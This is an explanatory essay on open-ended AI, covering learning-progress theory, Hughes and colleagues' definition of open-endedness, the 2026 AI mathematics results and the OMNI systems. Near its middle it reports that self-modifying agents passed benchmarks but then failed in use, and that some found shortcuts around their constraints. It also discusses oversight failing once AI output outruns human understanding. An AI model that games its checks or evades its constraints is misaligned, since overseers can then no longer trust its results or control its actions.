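When several programs printed the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could plot the length of the shortest one against the running time allowed. They measured how much progress remained after different periods of stagnation, weighting the outputs by each prior. In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and less remained after longer stagnation. The remaining progress was again greater under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. Under the speed prior, it was greater than in the theory, especially for Rule 110,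 where no program finishes very quickly.

The theory converts bits of rules into steps with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so one more bit of stagnation can mean more steps than any real machine could run. The experiments matter because they show that the pattern also holds for ordinary step counts. But they use only tiny programs and involve no learner, so they don't test whether choosing tasks this way helps a system learn.

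### From ideal profiles to real learners

The profile counts the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. A program that prints the squares runs in an instant, but people didn't find the law that describes a falling apple until the seventeenth century. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the ideal profile. If it doesn't, a plateau may mean only that the learner is stuck.

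POET's crouching walker is an example. A rule based on recent progress might have abandoned the flat course while that walker was stuck in its crouch, before a standing walker arrived from another course. The theory can describe this as a new profile, since the system had gained new knowledge, but the old plateau would still have been a poor guide to later progress.

Persistence may also be more worthwhile with real subjects than with random strings. In an earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2026), Herrmann and Schmidhuber emphasise that their result depends heavily on the kinds of objects in the world. They suggest that living things and the weather have regularities at many scales, so that each discovery exposes new puzzles. With such objects, a long history of steady progress should be a better sign of further progress than the date of the last breakthrough. They don't yet have a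 prior that describes such a world.

### Many learnable things are dull

A learner can make progress on something nobody cares about, such as rearranging silverware, so Zhang and colleagues combined learning progress with a language model's judgment of what is interesting.

Compression progress handles some of these cases better. If the program keeps a separate average for each way of arranging silverware, a thousand arrangements count as a thousand tasks. A good compressor would find the rule they share, after which further arrangements would bring almost no reward.

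In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks describes a harder case from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose a 100-bit seed produces a million bits. The agent first stores the whole sequence because it can't find a pattern. Then it looks up the seed, and the million bits shrink to the seed and a short program. Compression improves enormously, but most people would find this very uninteresting. An agent that could build such generators could keep making gains like this forever.

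The size of the reward depends on how the agent counts running time. If the agent ignores running time, knowing the seed saves nothing, because a short program could try every seed until one matched. If each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of program length, as in the speed prior, trying all 2<sup>100</sup> seeds adds slightly more bits than storing the right one, and learning the seed saves only about 7 bits. But a real agent can't try 2<sup>100</sup> seeds, and Looks points out that the theory was designed for agents with limited computing power.

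Looks's remedy is to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. Progress on faces or on the knowledge in books would count, while progress on the pseudorandom sequence would not. This blocks the trick, but someone or something has to set the weights, and those weights then determine much of what counts as interesting.

### What the formula leaves open

A related criticism is that a learner should consider an object's content as well as its own record of progress on that object. A mathematician may keep working on a problem after years without success because it resembles others that were eventually solved. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that judging by content amounts to choosing a prior. An experienced learner could expect steady progress on a mathematical proof and an early plateau on noisy data, while a learner without such knowledge can rely only on its record of progress.

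The reply keeps the theory consistent, but it makes much of the judgment depend on the prior, because the same record can justify continuing under one prior and giving up under another. A system could learn its prior from its own experience, by recording which kinds of object had rewarded further study, and then no person would have to say what is interesting. If it learned the prior from human writing instead, it would adopt human expectations about which subjects are deep.

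People also decide what there is to make progress on. In the Minecraft experiment, they wrote the list of 107 items and defined success. In Schmidhuber's theory, a designer chooses the compressor and the sensors, and a camera in a library will pick up different regularities from one pointed at a fish tank. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that learning progress is only as good as the objective it is measured against, and many objectives are too narrow to support open-ended learning.

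These choices leave more to the learner than Picbreeder does, where people pick their favourites, because the program can keep finding regularities that its designers never thought of, though only those present in its environment. Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that artificial data may reward a learner at first and then leave it nothing more to learn, and they call for synthetic environments with structure at many scales.

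## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Learning progress and compression progress both measure how much a learner improves. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a similar measurement but put the learner outside the system, as an observer of what it produces. They call a system open-ended if its artifacts keep surprising the observer while the observer keeps learning from them. They argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended.

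### A definition based on prediction

The observer sees the system's artifacts one at a time and tries to predict later ones. The definition uses four symbols:

- *X<sub>T</sub>* is the artifact that the system produces at time *T*.
- *X̂<sub>t</sub>* is the observer's statistical model after seeing every artifact up to time *t*.
- ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the loss, a number that measures how badly this model predicts *X<sub>T</sub>*.
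- E[…] is the average over any randomness in the system, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of it.

The system is **novel** if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a still later time *T*′ > *T* such that

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In other words, however far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict will come later. The system is **learnable** if, for every *T* and any two earlier times *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

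E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

The observer has seen more artifacts at *t*′ than at *t*, so this condition means that a longer history always makes an artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions.

The paper's informal example is a research student who follows another lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, so the papers are novel to that student. They are learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

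Neither condition is enough by itself. A screen of static stops being novel once the observer has learned the odds. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays surprising, but seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

### The observer decides what counts

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the system novel but not learnable, because it can't grasp the principles behind the designs. A person studying aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for that person. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand the designs, but they might not surprise it.

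Hughes and colleagues locate interest in the loss, which the observer chooses, and neither condition uses the word "interesting". In their example, a research student ignores a paper's font and studies its method. If the loss counted every mark on the page, a change of font would count as novel, but the student's loss leaves fonts out. Observers who care about different features can therefore disagree about the same system. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that it makes novelty subjective.

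The only restriction on the loss is that the observer must choose it without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones and give the system the credit. But the loss doesn't have to measure anything worth predicting.

### A random walk passes the test

A calculation that is not in the paper shows why this matters. Suppose a counter starts at zero, and each toss of a fair coin adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. The artifacts are the counter's successive values, which form a random walk. The observer predicts these values, and the loss is the squared error.

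After *t* tosses, the counter is as likely to rise as to fall, so the best prediction for any later time is its current value. The error at time *T* is then the sum of the *T* − *t* tosses in between. When we square that sum and take the average, the products of different tosses cancel out, and each toss multiplied by itself contributes 1. The result is

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*

| Tosses seen so far | Average loss for toss 10 | Average loss for toss 20 | Average loss for toss 100 |
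|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 92 |

The walk is novel because the losses grow along each row, and learnable because they shrink down each column. Both patterns continue forever, so the walk is open-ended without limit, even though nothing interesting happens. The observer learns only the counter's current position, never a rule that would help with anything else. Schmidhuber's compression criterion gives a more sensible result here, because a record of fair coin tosses can't be compressed.

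A cleverer observer would not change the result, because no method can predict a fair coin. Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that favours explanations a short program can express. Even an observer using this method would make the same errors.

The paper's Appendix A discusses several subtleties of the definition but doesn't mention random walks. The closest thing to a reply is an alternative version of learnability, in which the probability that extra history makes a prediction worse must be below some number δ. The walk fails this version if δ is small, because seeing one more toss makes the forecast for 1,000 tosses ahead worse exactly half the time, although it lowers the average loss from 1,000 to 999. Real research would probably fail too,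 because reading one more paper hardly helps a student predict a paper from ten years later. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether δ should depend on the times involved, and a δ large enough for research to pass might also let the walk pass.

The paper's Appendix B restates the definition in terms of compression, replacing the loss with the number of bits needed to describe an artifact. The random walk also meets this version of the definition. Specifying where the counter will be 100 tosses from now takes about 4.4 bits on average, and specifying where it will be 400 tosses from now takes about 5.4.

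A different loss does exclude the walk. If the observer predicts each toss instead of the running total, the average loss stays the same, so the walk fails the novelty condition. Whether the walk counts as open-ended therefore depends on which of the two the observer cares about, and the definition doesn't determine which choice is right. It provides a precise test for open-endedness only once someone has decided what is worth predicting. Novelty search likewise required a researcher to choose the behaviour measure.

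### A rival definition based on useful information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make a related objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. An agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, so they propose measuring how much an agent needs to know to do well.

They work with bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an uncertain reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

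*B*<sub>ρ</sub> = the smallest value of I(θ; *A*) among all ways of choosing an action *A* that earn at least ρ on average

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; *A*) is how much information about those facts the choice of action reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to time.

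Most standard bandits fail this test. Naming the best of 1,024 buttons takes only 10 bits, so no further information can be useful. With infinitely many unrelated buttons, the useful information grows at most with the logarithm of time, reaching no more than about 20 bits after a million presses.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes. It works like an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help. An agent has to learn which ones help, and there are always more to test.

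This definition captures the idea that progress should require new knowledge, and it gives no credit for merely keeping track of a counter. But it needs a reward that someone has to choose, and it also admits an endless row of switches, which is not much more interesting than a coin.

### How long a system stays open-ended

Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind call a system infinitely open-ended if it meets both of their conditions over any length of time, and finitely open-ended if it meets them only up to some time τ.

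An observer's memory can limit how long something remains open-ended for them. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. At first the articles are surprising, and the earlier ones help with the later ones. Eventually the reader starts to forget earlier material, and the articles stop being learnable. For example, the chain rule is harder to follow for someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is. In a narrower subject, such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would instead run out of new articles, so the material would stop being novel.

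Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to several AI systems, with people as the observers.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended. The artifacts it produced were successive versions of its strategy. They were novel because they won with moves professionals would rarely play, and learnable because people got better results against AlphaGo by studying it. It kept finding strategies that beat people who had learned from earlier ones.

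Other observers would not consider the system open-ended. An oracle that knew perfect play would never be surprised, and an average player would eventually stop learning because the games had become too strange. An open-ended system also isn't necessarily thorough. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

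AdA is an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Training prioritises tasks from which the agent can still learn, and an observer would see it acquire new skills in an order that makes sense. The novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended. They attribute the plateau to the limits of the agent and its world, because a larger agent and more tasks both improved the results. They expect POET to level off for a similar reason, once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

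Foundation models trained on fixed data are not open-ended. If a model could learn the patterns in its data, an observer could in principle learn them too, and after that nothing the model produced would be novel to the observer.

This last verdict is weaker than the others. No person could learn everything in a large model's training data, so for human observers the model resembles the Wikipedia example and could go on surprising them for a very long time. A finite set of facts can also have endless consequences. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, but mathematicians haven't run out of theorems. Hughes and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a model could in principle use its context (the text it is currently processing) to keep recombining ideas if something outside the model checked the results. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can do this.

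### The argument in four steps

The case for open-endedness in superhuman AI goes roughly like this:

1. A superhuman AI is one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses them must be able to do this too.
3. Training on a fixed collection of data is unlikely to produce this ability.
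4. Foundation models can guide an open-ended search toward discoveries that matter to people, which earlier systems could do only in narrow domains.

One practical reason for step 3 is that developers may soon run out of high-quality text and images, but the main reason is that discovery depends on experience. To keep surprising and teaching an observer, a system has to take account of what it has already produced and what the observer now believes. A system could learn this skill from a dataset with many examples of how discoveries came about, but people seldom record that process neatly or completely.

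Hughes and colleagues argue that anyone is unlikely to be able to efficiently collect, in advance, the data needed to train a superhuman AI. They don't claim that such a dataset is impossible, since any superhuman AI that does get built will have learned from some total body of data. Their alternative is modelled on the scientific method, in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, tests it against evidence and uses the result to decide what to try next.

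For step 4, they point out that a foundation model has absorbed a great deal of human knowledge and taste. It can therefore stand in for the human observer as a "proxy observer" inside the system, steering it toward things people would find novel and learnable. They sketch four ways to build such a system: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms. In 2024, they thought such a system might be only a few steps away.

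### A conclusion built into the definition

Steps 1 and 2 describe what a superhuman AI would be like, while steps 3 and 4 are about how to build one. Even if every superhuman AI is open-ended, developers might build one by some other method and find that open-endedness came with it.

The move from step 1 to step 2 depends on which tasks the "wide range" includes. If it includes making new discoveries without end, then a superhuman AI is open-ended by definition, and we learn nothing new from the argument. If it doesn't, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI could be better than any person at surgery, translation, tax law and programming without ever asking a question of its own.

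An AI can perform a task perfectly without being open-ended. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't be beaten, but it has nothing left to discover. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point in their appendix about algorithms that build general AI automatically. If such an algorithm's goal were to pass a Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation, it would not have to produce anything new once it had succeeded.

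They could reply that most of the world is not like noughts and crosses. New problems keep arising in medicine and engineering, so a system that stopped learning would eventually fall behind people who kept learning. This seems right, and it is a better argument than the one from the definition. But it requires only that the AI can adapt to new problems as they arrive, and those problems could come from people or the world itself.

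The random walk also makes the conclusion less useful. Open-endedness can still be necessary for superhuman AI even if a coin-tossing program has it, but proving that it is necessary is little help in building one.

### Artifacts that people can't follow

The argument also depends on who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues conclude that further progress toward superhuman AI requires systems that are open-ended for a human observer. But as an AI becomes more advanced, its artifacts may become harder to understand. If people can no longer learn from them, like the mouse in the aircraft example, the system isn't open-ended for people, however inventive it is.

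A superhuman AI could exist without being open-ended if the observer has to be human. If any observer will do, the AI may be open-ended only for itself or for another AI. The definition allows a system to observe itself, and Hughes and colleagues note that an AI with a better memory than ours might judge itself open-ended long after humans had stopped following it.

They recognize the problem and treat it as a reason to build these systems differently. They think an open-ended system worth building must help people understand its discoveries, through explanation or teaching. People also can't properly oversee a system if they don't understand what it produces. This is a sensible goal for designers, but a superhuman AI wouldn't necessarily meet it.

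Some developers already plan for outputs that people can't judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) addresses the problem that open-ended research may produce work that even experts can't reliably assess, leaving the model itself as the best available judge. In the proposed method, a single model designs and runs teams of agents, evaluates their work, and trains on the records of what they did. After two rounds, its performance per unit of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times higher on four public benchmarks. These results show that a model can improve using its own judgments as a guide, but not whether those judgments stay sound on work that no person can check.

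### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics offers the best evidence so far on whether superhuman ability requires open-endedness, because AI systems solved many famous problems in 2026. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade.

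On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%. One of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November, and it describes AI as superhuman at solving open problems.

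People had posed most of these problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August were answers to questions from Paul Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

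If open-endedness means choosing what to explore, these results count against the claim that superhuman ability requires it. The models surpassed mathematicians at answering hard questions without having to decide which questions were worth asking. But mathematics is only one domain, and the argument is about AI that is superhuman across many. Choosing good questions is also a large part of what mathematicians do, so a system that can't do it hasn't surpassed them at the whole job. Some leading mathematicians interviewed by Live Science speculated that AI may soon invent new fields and take up problems nobody has considered.

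The results look more favourable to Hughes and colleagues under their formal definition. Its two conditions, novelty and learnability, don't depend on who posed the problem. AlphaGo qualifies even though people invented Go and set the aim of winning, and a list of open problems could play the same role as the rules of Go. The results then have to be novel to mathematicians and learnable by them.

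The solutions were certainly novel. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis had seemed like "complete science fiction".

There is also some evidence that they are learnable. Another contributor, Roman Sauer, recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. An expert can evidently follow such a proof and may learn where else a familiar method works. But recognising your own idea is much easier than absorbing 722 papers, one of which is 199 pages long. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas if and when they understand them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises funding for workshops and conferences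 on understanding major AI results, which suggests that mathematicians need more than a published proof to understand them.

The definition suggests a way to test this. One group of mathematicians could study the model's first hundred solutions while another group studies none. Both groups would then predict which remaining problems the model will solve and how. If the first group's predictions were no better, the solutions would be surprising but not learnable in the sense Hughes and colleagues intend.

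Sauer's example also raises the question of how far the models go beyond what people already know. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted AI's mathematical advances into two kinds, counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples. Some of the other results build on one another, so the model was making some of its own stepping stones toward problems that people chose. The proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other results from the same release, and four other papers cite the paper on the Riemann hypothesis.

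### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that foundation models would soon stop improving if developers only scaled up training on passive data (data collected beforehand). They also thought this method would not be enough to reach superhuman AI.

The continued improvement of AI models doesn't refute the forecast, because developers no longer rely on passive data alone. The OpenAI researchers behind a model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that they trained it with reinforcement learning and let it think for hours instead of minutes. The extra time brought surprising gains. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) reports that leading labs now buy thousands of reinforcement learning environments.

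Falling returns from passive data would explain this shift, but labs would also have made it if those returns had held up and reinforcement learning added further gains. To settle the question, someone would have to train a model of today's size on passive data alone and publish the results. The forecast is therefore plausible but largely untested.

The method that developers added only partly matches the one that Hughes and colleagues recommended. It lets a model learn from the results of its own actions, as they wanted. But in a typical environment of the kind invertedpassion describes, a human expert designs the task, the materials and the standard for success. This is closer to the hand-made curriculum that Wang and colleagues compared with POET than to POET itself. AI agents are starting to take over parts of this design work, which could make the method more open-ended.

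The evidence on whether AI can now improve itself is mixed. According to invertedpassion, the evaluation group METR found that the pace of AI research progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, conclude that full self-improvement has not arrived. They tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks and scored each by how much of the gap it closed between a working baseline and the best possible result. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about the initial stage of training.

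These findings may be compatible. AI can speed up a lab where people still set the direction, even if it can't yet run the research alone. The benchmark percentages may also understate the models' ability, because the best possible result is sometimes an ideal, such as zero error, that no researcher could reach either.

### Companies that pursue open-ended AI

Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since co-founded a company on the same idea. Recursive Superintelligence launched in May 2026 with $650 million, and Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes its announcement that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. Amazon's cloud division supplies Recursive with computing power, and in an Amazon press release Recursive describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments,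 checks the results and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment.

Rocktäschel also expects people to have trouble keeping up with new knowledge. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that he draws on novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to take in. Under the 2024 definition, a system that passed this point without helping people understand its discoveries would no longer be open-ended for them.

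Sakana AI has set up a laboratory in Tokyo to build what it calls open-ended, self-improving systems with modest computing power. One of its earlier projects, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps a growing collection of AI agents that rewrite their own code. It more than doubled its initial score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering.

Both companies are starting with AI research. This makes selection easier than in most fields, because a program can run new code and measure whether it performs better. But the measurements can mislead. Sakana AI says it has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. It regards such failures as the central engineering problem of self-improving AI.

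## Language models as judges of interest: OMNI and its successors

Outside fields like AI research, few open-ended searches can rely on a benchmark. A robot in a simulated kitchen could learn to slice a potato, fill a mug or line up the forks, and no standard test ranks these skills. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), which uses a language model to choose among such skills.

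### Goodhart's law and the case for a model

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working well once people make it their target. Longer essays may tend to be better, for example, but if a teacher starts marking by length, pupils will pad their essays.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for novelty, diversity and curiosity have all failed in this way. A search algorithm tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores well, so it tends to find candidates that score well but aren't interesting. In the open maze, novelty search rewarded robots for driving off into empty space. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a formula that avoids this problem.

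People can often recognise something interesting without being able to define it. A foundation model might have picked up some of this ability, because it is trained on a vast amount of human writing and people often write about what excites or bores them. Zhang and colleagues call a model used to judge what is interesting a "model of interestingness".

This is a good reason to expect that a language model has absorbed human tastes, but it could still apply them badly to an unfamiliar learner. The model's judgment is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

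### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI keeps the learning-progress criterion and adds the language model as a filter. In its basic form, it works from a fixed list of tasks:

1. **Test the agent.** At intervals, the program measures the agent's success rate on every task and corrects it for luck. If the agent succeeds at rate *s* and random actions succeed at rate *r*, the corrected rate is (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task where random actions succeed 20% of the time gets 50%.
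2. **Weight by learning progress.** Tasks on which the corrected rate is changing fastest get the largest weights, by a version of the formula that Kanitscheider and colleagues used in Minecraft.
3. **Sort the tasks.** The program takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and counts it as interesting. It then gives the language model the interesting tasks found so far, described as things the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring. It repeats this until it has sorted every task.
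4. **Cut the boring tasks.** The program multiplies their weights by 0.001, leaves the other weights alone, and rescales them all so that they add up to 1.
5. **Practise.** It draws tasks at random with these probabilities, and the agent trains on them.

Suppose there are five tasks in Crafter, the two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The success rates and learning-progress weights below are invented.

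| Task | Success rate | Learning-progress weight | Verdict | Weight after the cut | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90% | 0.05 | interesting | 0.05 | 14.3% |
| Collect 2 wood | 70% | 0.30 | boring | 0.0003 | 0.09% |
| Collect 3 wood | 50% | 0.35 | boring | 0.00035 | 0.10% |
| Place a table | 30% | 0.20 | interesting | 0.20 | 57.0% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 10% | 0.10 | interesting | 0.10 | 28.5% |

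"Collect wood" comes first because it has the highest success rate. The model then labels the two repeats boring, so the next interesting task is placing a table. OMNI spends about 0.2% of the practice on the repeats, compared with the 65% it would have spent using learning progress alone.

The prompt for Crafter describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible. It lists what the player already does well, and GPT-3, the model in this experiment, has to label each of the other tasks true (interesting) or false (uninteresting). The prompt includes three worked examples before this question. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting. The other two examples also mark repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. GPT-3 therefore didn't have to work out from its general knowledge that repeats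 are boring.

### The three experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with choosing tasks at random, in ten runs per method. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% of the time in the kitchen. The table gives the medians.

| Test | Random tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
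| Crafter, tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI, tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the 1,023 extremely hard tasks were impossible because the program recorded every attempt as a failure. Only the 15 interesting tasks and their 90 boring repeats could be learned, and OMNI learned most of them.

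The experimenters had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. The original game has 22 tasks, and they kept the 15 that had nothing to do with survival. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can, after seeing examples, apply a distinction people have already drawn, but not that it can find something interesting that nobody had thought of.

The total of 82 tasks is more informative because it includes the boring ones. OMNI hardly practised those directly but still learned more tasks of all kinds, probably because Crafter's tasks build on one another. An agent learning to make an iron pickaxe has to collect wood and stone, often several times. In this game, the tasks people find interesting are also good practice for the others, which may not be true elsewhere.

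BabyAI is a grid of small rooms where an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball" or "open a door". Zhang and colleagues chained up to five instructions together to make 1,364 tasks. The worked examples they gave GPT-4 again included the principle that recombining familiar instructions is not interesting. OMNI learned twice as many tasks as learning progress alone, but its average success rate across all tasks was still below 1%.

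In a simulated kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional environment, OMNI had no list of tasks to choose from. GPT-4 received the tasks the agent could and couldn't do, proposed three new ones, and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

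The kitchen prompt contained no worked examples, which makes it a better test of the model's own sense of what to learn. However, the other two methods drew their tasks from random combinations of up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up some bread. Most of these combinations were too hard, according to Zhang and colleagues, so GPT-4 may have won mainly because it proposed tasks that the agent could do. A fairer comparison would have asked GPT-4 for learnable tasks without mentioning interest.

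### Comparison with a perfect judge

To check the language model's judgements, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an "oracle", a hand-written rule that always gave the labels they considered correct. In Crafter, the oracle gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and cut the weight of all the others. In BabyAI, it favoured tasks with a single instruction, because the agents never mastered even those within the available training time.

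OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both games, and only one of the statistical tests showed a significant difference. This is good evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 reproduced the experimenters' labels closely enough for training. But the experimenters wrote the oracle, so the comparison can't show whether their labels were the best ones.

A harder version of Crafter added 105 pairs of tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and these pairs also counted as boring. OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. The oracle's lead over OMNI was statistically significant at some points in training.

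Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler judge in this version. It converted each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar descriptions, and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. This is close to novelty search with a learned behaviour measure. The simpler judge had matched GPT-3 when the only boring tasks were numerical repeats, but it did significantly worse with the pairs. "Collect wood and stone" is longer than "collect wood" and worded rather differently, so it can look new even if the agent already does both parts well. This result is the paper's best evidence that a language model can do more than measure how different two tasks are.

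### When the learner isn't like a person

Another version of Crafter included synonymous tasks, such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled them boring, as most people would. But the agent had no prior knowledge of language, so it had to learn separately what each wording meant. It learned 307 tasks with OMNI, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, but 389 with an oracle that treated the synonyms as worth practising.

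When Zhang and colleagues stated in the prompt that the agent saw synonyms as completely different tasks, the total rose to 393. They knew this about the agent because they had designed the problem. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their judgements after analysing the agent's success rates, which suggests that a model could sometimes discover such differences without being told.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object more generally that OMNI amounts to asking what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what helps an artificial learner most. The synonyms support their point, although that case is easy to fix. Writing the right note would be much harder if nobody had noticed how the learner differed from people.

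### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as code

A list of Crafter tasks runs out, and even the kitchen has only a few dozen kinds of object. *OMNI-EPIC* removes some of this limit by having language models write the whole environment as a computer program. The system runs in a loop:

1. **Retrieve.** The program picks a random task from the archive and finds the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed.
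2. **Propose.** A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. **Write the code.** A model turns the description into Python code for the simulated world, the reward, the end of an attempt and the test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
4. **Check for interest.** Another model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If the verdict is "boring", the program discards the task.
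5. **Train.** A simulated robot practises the task, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar one.
6. **File the result.** Solved tasks go into the archive. If the robot fails, a model may revise the task, and persistent failures also go into the archive, marked as such.

The second check is there because the model that proposes a task sees only a small part of the archive, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one. But the check is lenient, since its prompt requires a task to meet only one of five conditions: it is new, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to people. In the run the paper describes in detail, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected only one task.

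To show how varied the tasks can become, the developers also ran 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that a robot would solve every task. The system started from three simple examples and produced tasks that included playing football, searching for a person in a two-storey building and cleaning up a construction site with moving vehicles.

The construction-site task shows the risk of that assumption. Its description calls for the robot to pick up bricks, metal and planks, but the robot can only push things. In the code, touching an object counts as picking it up. A task's description can therefore look interesting while its code tests something different.

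### What the check for interest adds

*OMNI-EPIC* includes the comparison that the kitchen experiment lacked. The developers removed every request for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipped the second check, but kept the instructions about difficulty. They then plotted all the tasks on a map, divided it into squares and counted how many squares each version reached. Over three long runs per version, the full system covered significantly more of the map, so asking for interesting tasks made the tasks more varied. The measure doesn't show whether the added variety was worthwhile.

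The opposite test, run only once, kept the requests for interesting tasks and removed those about difficulty. The robot then learned none of the generated tasks. A language model prompted only for interesting tasks may propose ones far beyond the learner's ability, so its judgment of interest works better as an addition to learning progress than as a replacement for it.

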